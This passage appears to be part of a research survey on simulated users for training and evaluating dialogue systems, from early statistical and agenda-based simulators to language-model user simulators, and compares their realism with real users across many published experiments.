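On the first turn, the simulator takes two acts from the stack and gives both cities. The system mishears Boston as Austin, implicitly confirms Austin, and asks for a time of day. The simulator pushes one act onto the stack for each part of that reply. Its second turn uses only the correction, so the time of day stays on the stack. When the system asks whether Boston is right, the simulator puts a "yes" on top, then takes three acts for its third turn and says yes, in the morning, on 14 November. The original goal did not include a time of day. The simulator added one when the system asked, which is one of the few ways its goal can change.

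Schatzmann and colleagues set the probabilities by hand because they wanted a method that works before any recordings exist. In one typical run, the dialogue manager trained on 60,000 simulated dialogues, and its performance levelled off after about 25,000. They then tested a learned policy on 40 people. Although the recognizer got almost 30 per cent of the words wrong, 145 of 160 dialogues (90.6 per cent) ended with the system recommending a place that met all the requirements. This is a good result for a simulator that had learned nothing from real users, but the test did not compare the policy with any other, and the experimenters gave each person a definite task with a solution, much like the goal inside the simulator. *Statistical User Simulation with a Hidden Agenda* calls training the same model on real dialogues an important next step.

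Other researchers dropped the hand-built structure and gave the predictor more context. In 2005, Georgila, Henderson and Lemon predicted the next user act from the last few states of the dialogue, or from about 290 features of the current state with learned weights. *How to Build User Simulators to Train RL-based Dialog Systems* (Shi, Qian and colleagues, 2019) describes two later simulators that used neural networks. In 2016, El Asri and colleagues trained a network that used the earlier dialogue to predict the user's next move in a restaurant search. In 2018, Kreyssig and colleagues built one that wrote the user's words directly instead of dialogue acts. Keeping the user's goal consistent became difficult again, because these networks had no stack to enforce it. Most later simulators are language models that researchers prompt or train to write the user's part.

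### Measuring how realistic they were

For years, few people who built simulators checked them closely against real callers. *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* (Schatzmann, Georgila and Young, 2005) compared the bigram, Levin and Pietquin simulators with real callers, after training all three on the same recordings. The data came from Communicator, an American research programme, and consisted of 697 calls to four travel-booking systems, a tenth of which were held back for testing.

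Their first test replays a real call up to some point, lets the simulator produce the caller's next turn, and compares it with what the caller did. Precision is the percentage of the simulated acts that match a real one. Recall is the percentage of the real acts that the simulator predicted. Suppose the system has just misheard Boston as Austin, and the real caller answers "no" and repeats the departure city. If the simulator repeats the departure city but also gives a date and a time, one of its three acts is right, so precision is 33 per cent. It has found one of the two real acts, so recall is 50 per cent. Only the type of act and the slot have to match, not the city itself. On the held-back calls, the simulators scored as follows:

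| Simulator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Bigram | 17.8 | 21.7 |
| Levin | 38.0 | 31.6 |
| Pietquin | 40.2 | 33.4 |

Even the best simulator got well under half of its acts right. It isn't clear how bad that is, because two real callers in the same position often do different things, and a plausible act counts as an error if the actual caller did something else. Schatzmann and colleagues say that no particular score would prove a simulator realistic, and they give no upper limit to compare scores against, such as how well one caller's turns predict another's.

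A simulator that always made the most likely move could also do quite well on this test while behaving nothing like a population of callers. The second test therefore compares whole sets of dialogues. Schatzmann and colleagues compared 150 dialogues from each simulator with the recordings on length, acts per turn, the mix of dialogue acts, and how often and how quickly callers got a booking.

The bigram caller talked too much and rarely completed a booking. It responded to every system act with one user act, whereas real callers often said nothing after an apology or an implicit confirmation. The other two simulated callers came close to the real average dialogue and turn lengths, but their dialogues varied too little in length and contained too few unintelligible acts. They also got their flights more often than real callers did, and took longer to do so. These differences were large enough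 to distinguish the simulated dialogues from the real ones with simple statistics.

Part of the gap may come from the dialogue manager rather than the simulators. Schatzmann and colleagues could not obtain the four original dialogue managers, so they wrote a new one that behaved like an average of them. They used the spread between the four original systems as a rough allowance for this, but several simulated results still fell outside it.

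They suggest two reasons why the simulated callers were slow but successful. Real callers may hang up sooner when a call goes badly. Or most of the real callers may have been novices, who got into long, confused calls and failed, while a few were experts who knew the system's limits and finished quickly. A simulator that uses the same probabilities for every caller doesn't represent either group.

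The Pietquin caller was less realistic than the Levin caller on completed bookings, even though only the Pietquin caller's behavior depended on its goal. It kept the same goal throughout and rarely mentioned anything outside it, while real callers changed their minds and asked for window seats or car insurance. Schatzmann and colleagues also had to infer the real callers' goals from what they said in the recordings, using the later value whenever a caller gave two. A caller who gave up on a morning flight because the system offered only evening ones would therefore appear to have wanted an evening flight all along.

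### Practising on one simulated caller and meeting another

Such errors may affect a system that learns from the simulator. At the time, researchers usually tested a learned policy on the same simulated user it had trained with. Also in 2005, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues, in *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, tested each policy on the other simulators as well.

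They trained the same three simulators on the 697 Communicator calls, which came from 97 people, and reduced the task to booking a one-way flight with four slots: departure city, destination, date and time. Each slot is unknown, known or confirmed, which gives 3⁴ = 81 states. In each turn, the system can request each slot, confirm it implicitly, confirm it explicitly or leave it alone, which gives 4⁴ = 256 actions. Hanging up replaces the action that leaves all four slots alone. Simple rules excluded the senseless pairs among the 81 × 256 = 20,736 pairs of state and action, such as confirming a slot that is still unknown.

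The dialogue manager learned by Q-learning, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s. After each step it updates the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max Q(s′, a′))

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions available there. The discount γ, set to 0.9, makes later rewards count for less. The learning rate α shrinks as the pair comes up more often. For example, if the old estimate is 5, α is 0.5, the reward is −1 and the best estimate in the new state is 10, the new estimate is 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−1 + 9) = 6.5. The system lost one point for every action and gained 20 for a booking with all four slots confirmed. Each policy had 100,000 training dialogues, and using ten times as many made no difference.

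The evaluation awarded 25 points for each filled slot and another 25 for each confirmed slot, and subtracted one point per system action. The policy trained on the bigram caller scored 129.9 when tested on that same caller, while the best of the four handcrafted Communicator systems scored 108.2. The policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin callers scored even higher on their own simulators, so by the standard of the time, all three policies had beaten the handcrafted systems.

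The bigram-trained policy's score fell to 62.9 when it was tested on the Pietquin caller. But the policies trained on the Levin and Pietquin callers did about as well on the bigram caller as the bigram-trained policy did.

The policy failed because the bigram simulator had wrongly learned that callers respond to implicit confirmations. In the recordings, callers often spoke after a turn that contained an implicit confirmation, presumably because the same turn also asked them a question, but the simulator didn't separate the effects of the two. The policy therefore often confirmed a slot with a statement and no question. The Pietquin caller usually stays silent after such a statement, especially if it is correct, so the system repeatedly tried to confirm the same slot and lost a point each time.

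The bigram simulator did harm because it had an inaccurate model of when people answer, not because it changed cities. Schatzmann and colleagues had too few recordings to estimate a probability for every city, so for these experiments they gave all three simulators a goal that supplied the cities and dates.

The comparison with the handcrafted systems also overstates the learned policies' advantage. The handcrafted systems' 108.2 comes from calls with real people, while the learned policies' 129.9 comes from calls with a simulator. All three learned policies opened the call by requesting all four slots at once, and on average they requested more than 90 per cent of the unknown slots in each state. The Communicator systems requested between 24 and 43 per cent. Real callers would probably have answered only some of the questions, and the recognizer would have made more errors on the long replies.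 None of the simulators modelled these problems, so testing the policies on one another's simulators did not reveal them.

In one check that did not depend on any simulator, Schatzmann and colleagues looked at whether real calls had gone better when the system happened to act more like a learned policy. The correlation was 0.28 for the Pietquin-trained policy, 0.21 for the Levin-trained one, and 0.16 (not statistically significant) for the bigram-trained one. The policies rank in the same order as before, but the correlations are weak, and no person ever used the policies.

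### What happened with people

Shi and colleagues tested learned policies with people. They used 1,310 recorded dialogues to build six simulators for a restaurant-booking task. Three chose the user's acts from a hand-written agenda, and three learned from the recordings. In each group, one simulator filled in templates, one retrieved real users' sentences, and one generated sentences with a neural network. In the learned group, that network handled everything from reading the system's message to writing the reply. They trained one booking system on each simulator, then had 100 crowdworkers try each system and report whether it had solved their task, with half a point for a partial solution.

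| Simulator used in training | Readers' rating of the simulator (out of 5) | Success on that simulator | Average success on all six | Tasks solved, according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agenda, templates | 4.50 | 98% | 82% | 81% |
| Agenda, retrieval | 3.74 | 93% | 94% | 91% |
| Agenda, neural | 3.36 | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| Learned, templates | 4.74 | 98% | 62% | 78% |
| Learned, retrieval | 4.01 | 97% | 57% | 82% |
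| Learned, all neural | 2.64 | 80% | 46% | 61% |

The system that did best with people had the second-lowest score on the simulator it was trained on. Its average score across all six simulators predicted its success with people much better. A simulated user can evidently look convincing in a transcript and still train a system poorly. Readers gave their highest rating to the learned simulator with templates, but the system trained on it solved fewer of people's tasks than four of the other five systems.

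Shi and colleagues attribute the learned simulators' weaker results to the narrow experience they gave the systems trained on them. These simulators mostly followed the main paths in the recordings and seldom asked whether anything else was on offer, while a rule made the agenda simulators ask. Systems trained on the learned simulators were therefore badly prepared for people who asked. The evidence for this explanation is uneven. With templates, the figures are 81 per cent for the agenda version and 78 per cent for the learned one, a difference well within the margin of error. The largest difference involves the all-neural simulator, which also had trouble sticking to its goal.

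Perplexity did not indicate a simulator's quality either. Shi and colleagues trained a small language model on each simulator's dialogues and measured how well it predicted real users' sentences. The two simulators that retrieved real sentences had the highest, and so worst, perplexity, at 34 and 29 against 7 to 13 for the others, yet the best dialogue system was trained with one of them. Across the six simulators, higher perplexity correlated strongly with higher human ratings of language variety, but not significantly with ratings of fluency.

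### When realism did not help

*User Simulation for Spoken Dialog System Development* (Ai, 2009) reports a case where a deliberately unrealistic simulator worked best. The system was a physics tutor whose policy chose between strong feedback, which says clearly whether an answer is right, and weak feedback, which does not. The aim was for students to sound certain more often. One simulator imitated how real students do on related groups of questions, and human judges had ranked it the most lifelike. A simpler one used students' success rates on individual questions, and a third answered at random. The fourth, the "restricted random" simulator, gave answers that were right or wrong, and certain or uncertain, with all four combinations equally likely.

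Ai trained a policy on 40,000 dialogues from each simulator and then ran 500 test dialogues per policy with the most lifelike simulated student. Each policy's score was the number of test dialogues that beat the median level of certainty under the original tutor, so a policy that changed nothing would score about 250. The policy from the restricted random simulator scored 413, while those from the lifelike, simpler and purely random simulators scored 240, 227 and 183. The lifelike simulator's policy scored lower than the restricted random simulator's even though it was trained and tested with the same simulated student.

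The likely cause is a shortage of data. About a quarter of the possible dialogue states never appeared in the recordings of real students, so a simulator that imitates those students seldom visits them, and the policy never learns what to do there. The restricted random simulator visits them regularly. Ai also checked whether the random simulator had helped only by imitating weak students, but simulators with success rates of 50, 40, 30 and 20 per cent all led to policies that scored below 250.

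Ai's result is too limited to overturn the Communicator result. The test used a simulated student and no people, the choice was between only two kinds of feedback, and the advantage mostly disappeared when the measure was the average level of certainty. But the result agrees with Shi and colleagues' explanation that a policy needs practice in unusual situations, and that a faithful imitation of a small set of recordings provides little of it. For testing a finished system, Ai still wanted simulated users to be as realistic as possible.

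### Five failures and their counterparts in chat models

These experiments exposed five kinds of failure. Nobody has tested whether they also occur in chat models, so the counterparts suggested for each are conjecture. The same mistakes would be harder to see in a chat model, because there is no simulated caller to reveal them with an obvious error, such as asking to fly from New York to New York.

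A simulator has shifting goals if its turns do not read like one person pursuing a goal. A chat model with this fault would guess the user's aim afresh from each message. If a tenant began by saying that they wanted to stay on good terms with the landlord, and ten messages later asked for a letter about the deposit, the model might write a threat of legal action. Pietquin's simulator had the opposite fault, a goal that could not change. A chat model with that fault would keep working out how to recover the deposit after the tenant had decided not to pursue it.

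Some simulators reproduce an average user who matches the population's overall statistics but no actual person. In their 2006 survey, Schatzmann and colleagues attribute this to predicting a user's next act from what other people did in the same position, without giving enough weight to what this user has done so far. Averaging users in this way can do harm. Lemon and Liu, cited by Ai, found that policies trained on expert users served novices badly, while policies trained on novices were acceptable to both groups. A chat model that assumed an average user would explain deposit law as if to someone halfway between a first-time tenant and a housing lawyer. Each reply might look reasonable on its own, so researchers would find the fault only by comparing replies to different people.

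A simulator's behavior also depends on the system used to record its training data. The Communicator systems led the conversation and asked callers for a few things at a time, and simulators trained on those calls kept cooperating when a policy asked for everything at once. People adapt to chatbots too. If users of an earlier assistant stopped pointing out its mistakes because it didn't help, a model trained on their conversations could learn to treat silence as agreement.

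Hand-set parameters replace evidence about users with the designer's beliefs, but they are not always worse. The agenda simulator's parameters were good enough to train a system that worked for 40 people, and Ai found that an expert's estimates led to policies about as good as those based on data from 20 students, and possibly better than those based on data from ten. A chat model has no such table of probabilities, but its developer's beliefs can get in through a system message that states users are beginners, or through training conversations in which someone invented the user's side. It would then be hard to tell which of the model's assumptions about users came from users.

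The last failure is training and testing on the same simulator, which made the bigram-trained policy look better than the best handcrafted system. A chat model runs the same risk when one language model plays the user, or judges the replies, in both training and evaluation. If the simulated tenants always respond warmly to sympathy, the chat model will learn to assume that tenants want sympathy, and it will score well for it in the evaluation. Testing with a different simulator would catch only the mistakes that the two simulators don't share. All three Communicator simulators accepted four questions at once, and two language models trained on much the same text could easily make the same mistake about what tenants want.

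## Language models as simulated users

Researchers can simulate users by prompting a chat model to play a user or by training a language model on the human side of real conversations. Chat models are rather bad at playing users, but this may not mean that they understand their users poorly.

Prompting is the usual way to simulate users because it needs no data and works for any task. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous and colleagues use a typical prompt. They tell the model that it is a human user with a certain goal, and that users make typos, are lazy because typing takes effort, and spread information over several messages. They also warn it not to overdo any of this. But the model has already been trained extensively to write the assistant's side of the conversation.

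### Flipping the conversation

Naous and colleagues also trained their own user models on WildChat, a public collection of conversations between ChatGPT and people in 192 countries. They removed near-duplicates, since a single prompt template could appear in as many as 81,196 conversations, and kept 384,336 conversations in English. They split the data by person, so that nobody's conversations appeared in both the training and test sets.

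A conversation with K user turns gives K + 1 training samples. The tenant's conversation about the deposit has two user turns, so it gives three:

| Sample | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The intent | "My landlord kept my deposit. Is that legal?" |
| 2 | The intent, the first question and the first reply | "He says I scratched the floor" |
| 3 | The intent and the whole conversation | A special end-of-conversation token |

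The 343,951 training conversations became 1,047,930 samples, so the average conversation had only about two user turns.

The intent is a short summary of what the user wants, such as getting advice about a withheld deposit. GPT-4o wrote one for each conversation, with instructions to leave out the details. Researchers need an intent to direct the simulated user to the task they want to study, but if it includes every detail, the model just copies it. Because GPT-4o had read the whole conversation, its summaries may hint at things the user had not yet thought of when writing the first message.

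The end-of-conversation token comes after the assistant's last reply. People usually leave a chatbot without saying why, so the model learns when they leave but not whether they got what they wanted.

Naous and colleagues trained two Llama base models this way, with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, and called the results UserLM-1b and UserLM-8b. They then measured how well these and other models predicted people's messages in the WildChat test set and in PRISM, a separate collection of 8,011 conversations that they had not used for training. The table gives perplexities, so lower is better:

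| Model | WildChat, no intent | WildChat, with intent | PRISM, no intent | PRISM, with intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, 1b | 37.7 | 29.1 | 84.0 | 53.5 |
| Base, 8b | 98.3 | 48.1 | 90.0 | 40.9 |
| Assistant, 1b | 26.1 | 16.1 | 35.0 | 20.8 |
| Assistant, 8b | 26.2 | 21.4 | 40.3 | 36.3 |
| UserLM-1b | 8.3 | 7.8 | 18.6 | 10.3 |
| UserLM-8b | 5.6 | 4.3 | 14.9 | 7.4 |

On PRISM, when the models are given the user's intent, UserLM-8b's average penalty is about 2.0 nats per token, compared with 3.6 for the assistant model of the same size. Its penalty is also lower without the intent, so hindsight in the intent summaries can't explain its lead.

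### Why a base model is the better start

When Naous and colleagues gave base models and assistants the same training on user turns, the base models gave much better results, even though the base models in this table mostly predict people worse than the assistants do. On PRISM, the 1b model reached a perplexity of 10.3 when it started as a base model and 18.5 when it started as an assistant. For the 8b model, the figures were 7.4 and 27.3.

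The likely explanation is that an untuned base model has trouble with the format. It has had little or no training on chat templates and stated intents, so it may not predict that a user's message comes next. An assistant has processed many user turns in that format, even if it was never trained to write them. The base models' scores also suggest this, because on WildChat without the intent, the 8b base model does far worse than the 1b one, which would be strange if the test mainly measured knowledge of people.

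Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, removed most of this handicap. They compared seven base models with the chat models made from them, and gave the base models each conversation as plain dialogue. The base models predicted people's messages about as well as their own output, whereas the chat models predicted their own output very well and people's messages much less well. The researchers also used MAUVE, a score from 0 to 1 for how closely the distributions of two collections of text match. The larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 against human messages from Reddit and two collections of chatbot conversations, and the chat models scored substantially lower.

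A base model easily learns the format from a million samples. It seems harder to train an assistant out of its habits, which Naous and colleagues attribute to the synthetic text developers use to tune assistants. This is some evidence that assistant training damages a model's ability to predict people, and that the damage can persist through a lot of retraining. It doesn't show what the assistants lost, which might mostly be the ability to imitate how people type.

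Starting from an assistant also has some advantages. In the tests described below, the 8b user model that started as an assistant sounded much less human but kept to its role and goal slightly better. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) built UserLM-8b's successor, UserLM-2.0, from a chat model. It did better than UserLM-8b on their measures even before they added reinforcement learning, but they had also dropped conversations with only one user turn from the training data.

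### Six tests of behavior

A simulated user also has to write messages of its own, so Naous and colleagues tested six kinds of behavior, all scored from 0 to 100:

| Test | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | UserLM-8b | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of wording in first messages | 66.1 | 74.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Overlap with the wording of the intent (lower is better) | 9.7 | 7.7 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending the conversation where the person did | 15.3 | 1.4 | 63.5 | – |
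| Sounding human to an AI-text detector | 0.0 | 3.3 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 80.2 | 38.9 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the original goal | 88.7 | 71.0 | 94.7 | – |

The score for endings combines precision and recall. In the role test, the simulated user has asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant says it isn't sure and asks the user for the answer. A simulator fails if it gives one, as GPT-4o did about six times in ten. In the last test, the assistant can't answer and suggests another topic, and a simulator fails if it accepts the change. No people took these last two tests, so we don't know whether a perfect score is realistic, and in the role test a real person might well guess at the answer.

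In Naous and colleagues' tests, making a model a better assistant didn't reliably make it a better simulated user. They make the stronger claim that better assistants make worse simulators, but GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini each won three of the six tests. GPT-4o was much worse at staying in the user's role and almost never ended a conversation, but it used more varied wording, copied less from the intent it was given and sounded very slightly more human. The models trained to simulate users did improve with size, with UserLM-8b beating UserLM-1b on every test.

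### The fall from 74.6 to 57.4 per cent

Naous and colleagues then had simulated users bring 65 mathematical word problems and small Python programming tasks to GPT-4o as the assistant. Each simulated user tried every task ten times. GPT-4o solved 74.6 per cent when another copy of GPT-4o played the user, and 57.4 per cent when UserLM-8b did. Naous and colleagues regard the lower figure as the more realistic estimate of how GPT-4o would do with people.

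Much of the fall may have happened because UserLM-8b left out information that the assistant needed. On mathematics, where success dropped from 85 to 46 per cent, UserLM-8b revealed only 76.5 per cent of the information needed to solve the problems, compared with 97.1 per cent for GPT-4o. On programming, where the two simulated users revealed similar amounts, success dropped only from 70 to 63 per cent. The overall scores imply that about a third of the tasks were mathematical, so mathematics accounts for roughly three quarters of the fall.

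Naous and colleagues also had to restrict UserLM-8b's output. They stopped it from ending conversations and from starting messages with "I", "You" or "Here", and they discarded any message longer than 25 words because long messages tended to give away the whole problem. These limits, which real users don't follow, made the conversations harder for the assistant. No people attempted the 65 tasks, so we can't tell from the experiment which figure is closer to the truth.

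### Old faults and a new one

Prompted chat models share several faults with the simulated callers of the telephone era. One is that they are too forthcoming, like the callers that accepted four questions at once. Kang and colleagues give an example from a travel-planning task in which the assistant opens by asking how the user is. The person and the base model both replied, in effect, that they were alright. The chat model replied that it was good and then asked for COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating, both preferences on its list. Gul and colleagues found that people in real chatbot conversations reveal on average 56 per cent of what they want in their first message, while the two prompted chat models they examined revealed 70 to 77 per cent.

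Prompted simulators also tend to continue conversations for too long. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports that real WildChat conversations averaged 4.3 turns, while those with most prompted simulators averaged between 6.5 and 8.6. An instruction about length brought the average down to 4.5. Conversations with a model that had plain fine-tuning on user turns were too short, averaging 3.6. Telling a simulator that it can leave may not be enough to make it realistic. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) describes a Google study of 4,146 shopping conversations in which the prompt told the simulator to quit if it became too annoyed. Its behavior still differed noticeably from people's.

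Simulated users have also long been too alike, and now they are alike in writing well. In *TRACER* (2026), evaluators noted a lack of human imperfections, such as typos and unfinished sentences, in 94 to 99 per cent of samples from prompted Gemini and Doubao models, but in only 3 per cent of samples from a 7-billion-parameter model trained to simulate users.

Simulators taking on the assistant's role is a new problem, because older simulators had only the user's role. Training on user turns reduces this problem but brings back an older one, which is that the simulator's behavior depends on the system users were talking to in the recorded conversations. According to *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, the first million WildChat conversations all involve GPT-3.5-Turbo or GPT-4 and took place between April 2023 and May 2024. A model trained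 on them learns how people talked to those assistants, and people may well talk differently to today's assistants.

### Simulated and real customers

Researchers often test AI agents on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks in which a language model plays a customer with a request, such as changing a flight or returning an order. In 2026, two groups replaced the simulated customer with people.

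Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 tasks, with three people for each task, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent was GPT-5.2 throughout. For each behavior, they compared the simulator's rate M with the human rate H:

score = 100 × 2 · min(M, H) / (M + H)

GPT-4o, for example, was polite in 49.0 per cent of its turns and people were polite in 15.3 per cent of theirs, which gives a score of 100 × 30.6 / 64.3 = 48. Zhou and colleagues averaged six scores to give each simulator an overall score from 0 to 100. Four were scores of this kind, for style, information, clarification and reactions to errors. The other two measured how closely the agent's success rates and the customers' ratings matched those with people. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The best simulator,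 DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and UserLM-8b scored only 62.0.

The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching as much as 77.8 per cent. It was lower with all four simulators built to imitate users or human conversation, including UserLM-8b. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the simulators' difficulty in following complicated instructions, not to realism. UserLM-8b sometimes even introduced itself as a customer service agent. This is another reason for caution about the fall to 57.4 per cent, since an assistant can fail simply because the simulated user plays its role badly.

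Zhou and colleagues tried to correct the faults they had found in simulated users by describing them in a prompt for GPT-5-mini. On 50 tasks, some behaviors moved closer to people's, but the overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) examines which people a simulated customer resembles. The study used 18 retail tasks that GPT-4o, as the agent, had attempted five times each with GPT-4o as the customer. It included three tasks for each possible number of successes, from zero to five, so the average success rate with the simulated customer was 50 per cent by design. With participants in the United States, the average was 45.2 per cent. The two averages are close because large errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8 per cent of the time on tasks where it had always failed with the simulated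 customer, but only 39.0 per cent of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five attempts. Across all six levels, the average error was 15.1 percentage points.

Chance probably explains part of the gap on the hardest tasks. If an agent's true success rate on a task is one in five, it will fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time. Chance doesn't so easily explain the differences between groups of people, who all faced tasks from the same set. The error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4 per cent of the time, against 50.6 per cent with the first).

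Conversations with people also failed for different reasons than those with simulated customers. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 49 per cent of the failures with simulated customers, but 24 per cent of those with people. With people, the customer was usually at fault, for example because they misunderstood something or did only part of what the task required. A developer who relied on the simulation would spend too much time on the agent's mistakes and too little on helping confused customers.

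The people in both studies were also role-playing, since they followed written instructions and had no real order to return. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* makes this point about the earlier comparisons. Real customers with money at stake might differ from the simulators even more.

### Where simulators did track people

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) report the most favorable evidence in *SimulatorArena*. They collected 909 conversations in which 107 crowdworkers used nine assistants for help with a mathematics problem or a piece of writing, and then rated the assistant. GPT-4o then played the user in similar conversations, and a separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistants. They tested whether the two sets of ratings would put the assistants in the same order.

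The rank correlation, where 1 would mean identical orders, was 0.61 for mathematics and 0.55 for writing when GPT-4o had a plain prompt that let it reason before each message. It rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when the prompt included a profile of the user, describing, for example, the length of their messages and how they gave feedback. When the judge rated the original human conversations, its ratings had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with people's ratings, so the simulated mathematics students came close to the best result possible with this judge.

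With the profiles, GPT-4o's average message to the mathematics tutor shrank from 89.5 words to 23.5, compared with 15.5 for people. However, GPT-4o had extracted each profile from the real conversation it was meant to simulate. The experiment therefore shows that a chat model can use a detailed description of a user, but not that it could have worked out the description without seeing that conversation. The correlations are also for averages over groups of conversations, and a simulator can rank assistants correctly without predicting how any one person's conversation will go.

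*ChatBench* (2025) found that, before fine-tuning, its user simulator could not reproduce people's mistakes, so it greatly overestimated how often a person and an AI would reach the right answer together. This was hard to fix without real data, but fine-tuning on real conversations about 237 questions brought the simulator's results closer to those of real people on 159 new questions.

Readers can mistake some simulators for humans. In *PersonaForge* (2026), annotators judged simulated sessions human 72 per cent of the time and real ones 75 per cent. But there were only 16 transcripts of each kind, and the annotators agreed with one another no more than chance would predict, so they may have been guessing. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators* (2026), human judges rated conversations from a prompted GPT-4o-mini very low for realism, while fine-tuned models with at most a billion parameters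 scored well. As Shi and colleagues found with their restaurant simulators, a convincing transcript is a poor guide to how useful the simulator will be.

### Staying on task and sounding human

Prompted chat models keep to their instructions but don't sound like people, while models trained on user turns sound like people but stray from their instructions. Gul and colleagues tried to get both qualities. They fine-tuned a model on user turns, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for covering the goals, ending at the right time and being classified as real by a detector trained to tell real users from simulated ones. They retrained the detector every 25 steps because a simulator trained against a fixed detector soon settled into a narrow style that the detector misclassified as real.

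A conversation counted as valid if it covered at least 80 per cent of the user's goals, ended properly, avoided some obvious faults and was classified as human by at least one of three detectors. Of UserLM-2.0's conversations, 46.2 per cent were valid, compared with 13.0 per cent for UserLM-8b, 6.7 per cent for a prompted GPT-5.6-Sol and 80.2 per cent for real conversations.

UserLM-2.0 succeeds partly because it only has to fool one detector. When Gul and colleagues trained a new detector specifically on UserLM-2.0's messages, it gave them an average probability of only 9 per cent of being real, against 96 per cent for people's messages. The figure for the model's messages had been 25 per cent before reinforcement learning, which made the model better at its task but also made its messages easier to identify for a detector trained on them.

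### Acting as a user and understanding one

Writing like a user and understanding one are different skills, so a chat model with these faults may still understand people well. Some of the faults are also default behavior that prompting can change. For example, GPT-4o wrote much shorter messages when its prompt specified a length.

Kang and colleagues provide a more direct test with what they call tandem models, in which a base model writes several candidates for the user's next message and a chat model picks one without changing it. They labelled each turn in a set of conversations by its function, such as giving information, and compared sequences of three turns with those in human conversations. On a scale where 0 is a perfect match, the tandem scored 0.28, the larger base models about 0.33, and the larger chat models between 0.32 and 0.39. The tandem's conversations were closer to human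 ones than those of either kind of model alone, and this suggests that the chat model could recognize a plausible user message better than it could write one.

Chat models are much less reliable at recognizing what users are like in general. In *ToolTurns* (2026), a chat model judge gave simulated users a higher average score than a reference set of human dialogues, 0.85 against 0.77, partly because it treated cooperation and long messages as signs of quality. Gul and colleagues replaced their detector with a chat model to reward simulated users for sounding natural. The resulting simulators passed the naturalness test in 14 and 24.5 per cent of conversations, depending on how the judge gave its verdict. With no reward for naturalness, simulators passed in 42 per cent.

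A chat model may be able to tell what would fit a particular conversation and still have too favorable a picture of users in general. That general picture would matter most at the start of a conversation, when the assistant has little else to go on. A model that expects clear and complete requests might assume a tenant's first two sentences contain everything relevant and never ask whether there was a written lease.

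Results about people's mistakes are the hardest to interpret. Kang and colleagues say that language models struggle to set aside what they know when playing someone who knows less, although base models do reproduce many typical human errors, at a lower rate. A chat model that can't produce a beginner's wrong method may also fail to see that a user is following one. But teachers can often recognize mistakes they would never make, and these studies did not test whether chat models can too.

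## What a chat model writes when it takes the user's turn

A more direct test than a prompted simulator gives the chat model no instructions about how to behave like a user. When the model finishes its reply, the software adds the marker that opens a user's message and lets the model keep writing instead of waiting for the person. If the model has learned how people respond to advice, it might follow the advice to ask the landlord for photographs and a repair bill with "What if he doesn't have any photographs?" Otherwise, it might just repeat the question about the deposit.

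### Follow-ups to the model's own answers

Shekkizhar, Cosentino and Earle ran this test in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* on 11 open models: eight sizes of Qwen3.5, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, and GLM-4.7. Each model answered questions from five benchmarks and then wrote the user's next message. GSM8K consists of school math problems, two other benchmarks contain expert-level science questions, and the last two test whether a model follows precise instructions.

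A message counts as a genuine follow-up if it refers to, reacts to or builds on something specific in the conversation. It fails if it repeats the question, continues the assistant's answer, plans how to do the task, or sets a new task. GPT-5.4-mini classified the messages, and AI researchers labelled a sample without seeing its labels. The two sets of labels agreed 90.5 per cent of the time on whether a follow-up was genuine (kappa 0.726, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed only 58.5 per cent of the time on the type of message, so the breakdown of failures is less reliable than the overall rate.

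The table gives the results for the Qwen3.5 family on GSM8K and on IFBench, one of the instruction-following tests. Under greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token. At temperature 1, it picks tokens at random according to the probabilities it assigns them.

| Qwen3.5 model, by parameters | GSM8K problems solved (%) | GSM8K follow-ups, greedy (%) | GSM8K follow-ups, temperature 1 (%) | IFBench follow-ups, greedy (%) | IFBench follow-ups, temperature 1 (%) |
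|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 41.6 | 1.0 | 13.7 | 3.0 | 27.7 |
| 2 billion | 62.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 0.7 | 21.7 |
| 4 billion | 86.5 | 0.0 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 25.0 |
| 9 billion | 89.5 | 0.5 | 7.7 | 2.0 | 36.0 |
| 27 billion | 95.8 | 0.0 | 22.0 | 1.0 | 30.7 |
| 35 billion | 95.8 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 0.3 | 13.3 |
| 122 billion | 95.9 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 0.7 | 25.3 |
| 397 billion | 96.8 | 0.8 | 18.0 | 9.7 | 43.7 |

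The larger models are far better at mathematics, but under greedy decoding none of the eight models follows up on more than 1 per cent of the GSM8K problems. Sampling raises every model's rate, to 22 per cent for the 27-billion-parameter model, but size is still a poor predictor of which models follow up more often.

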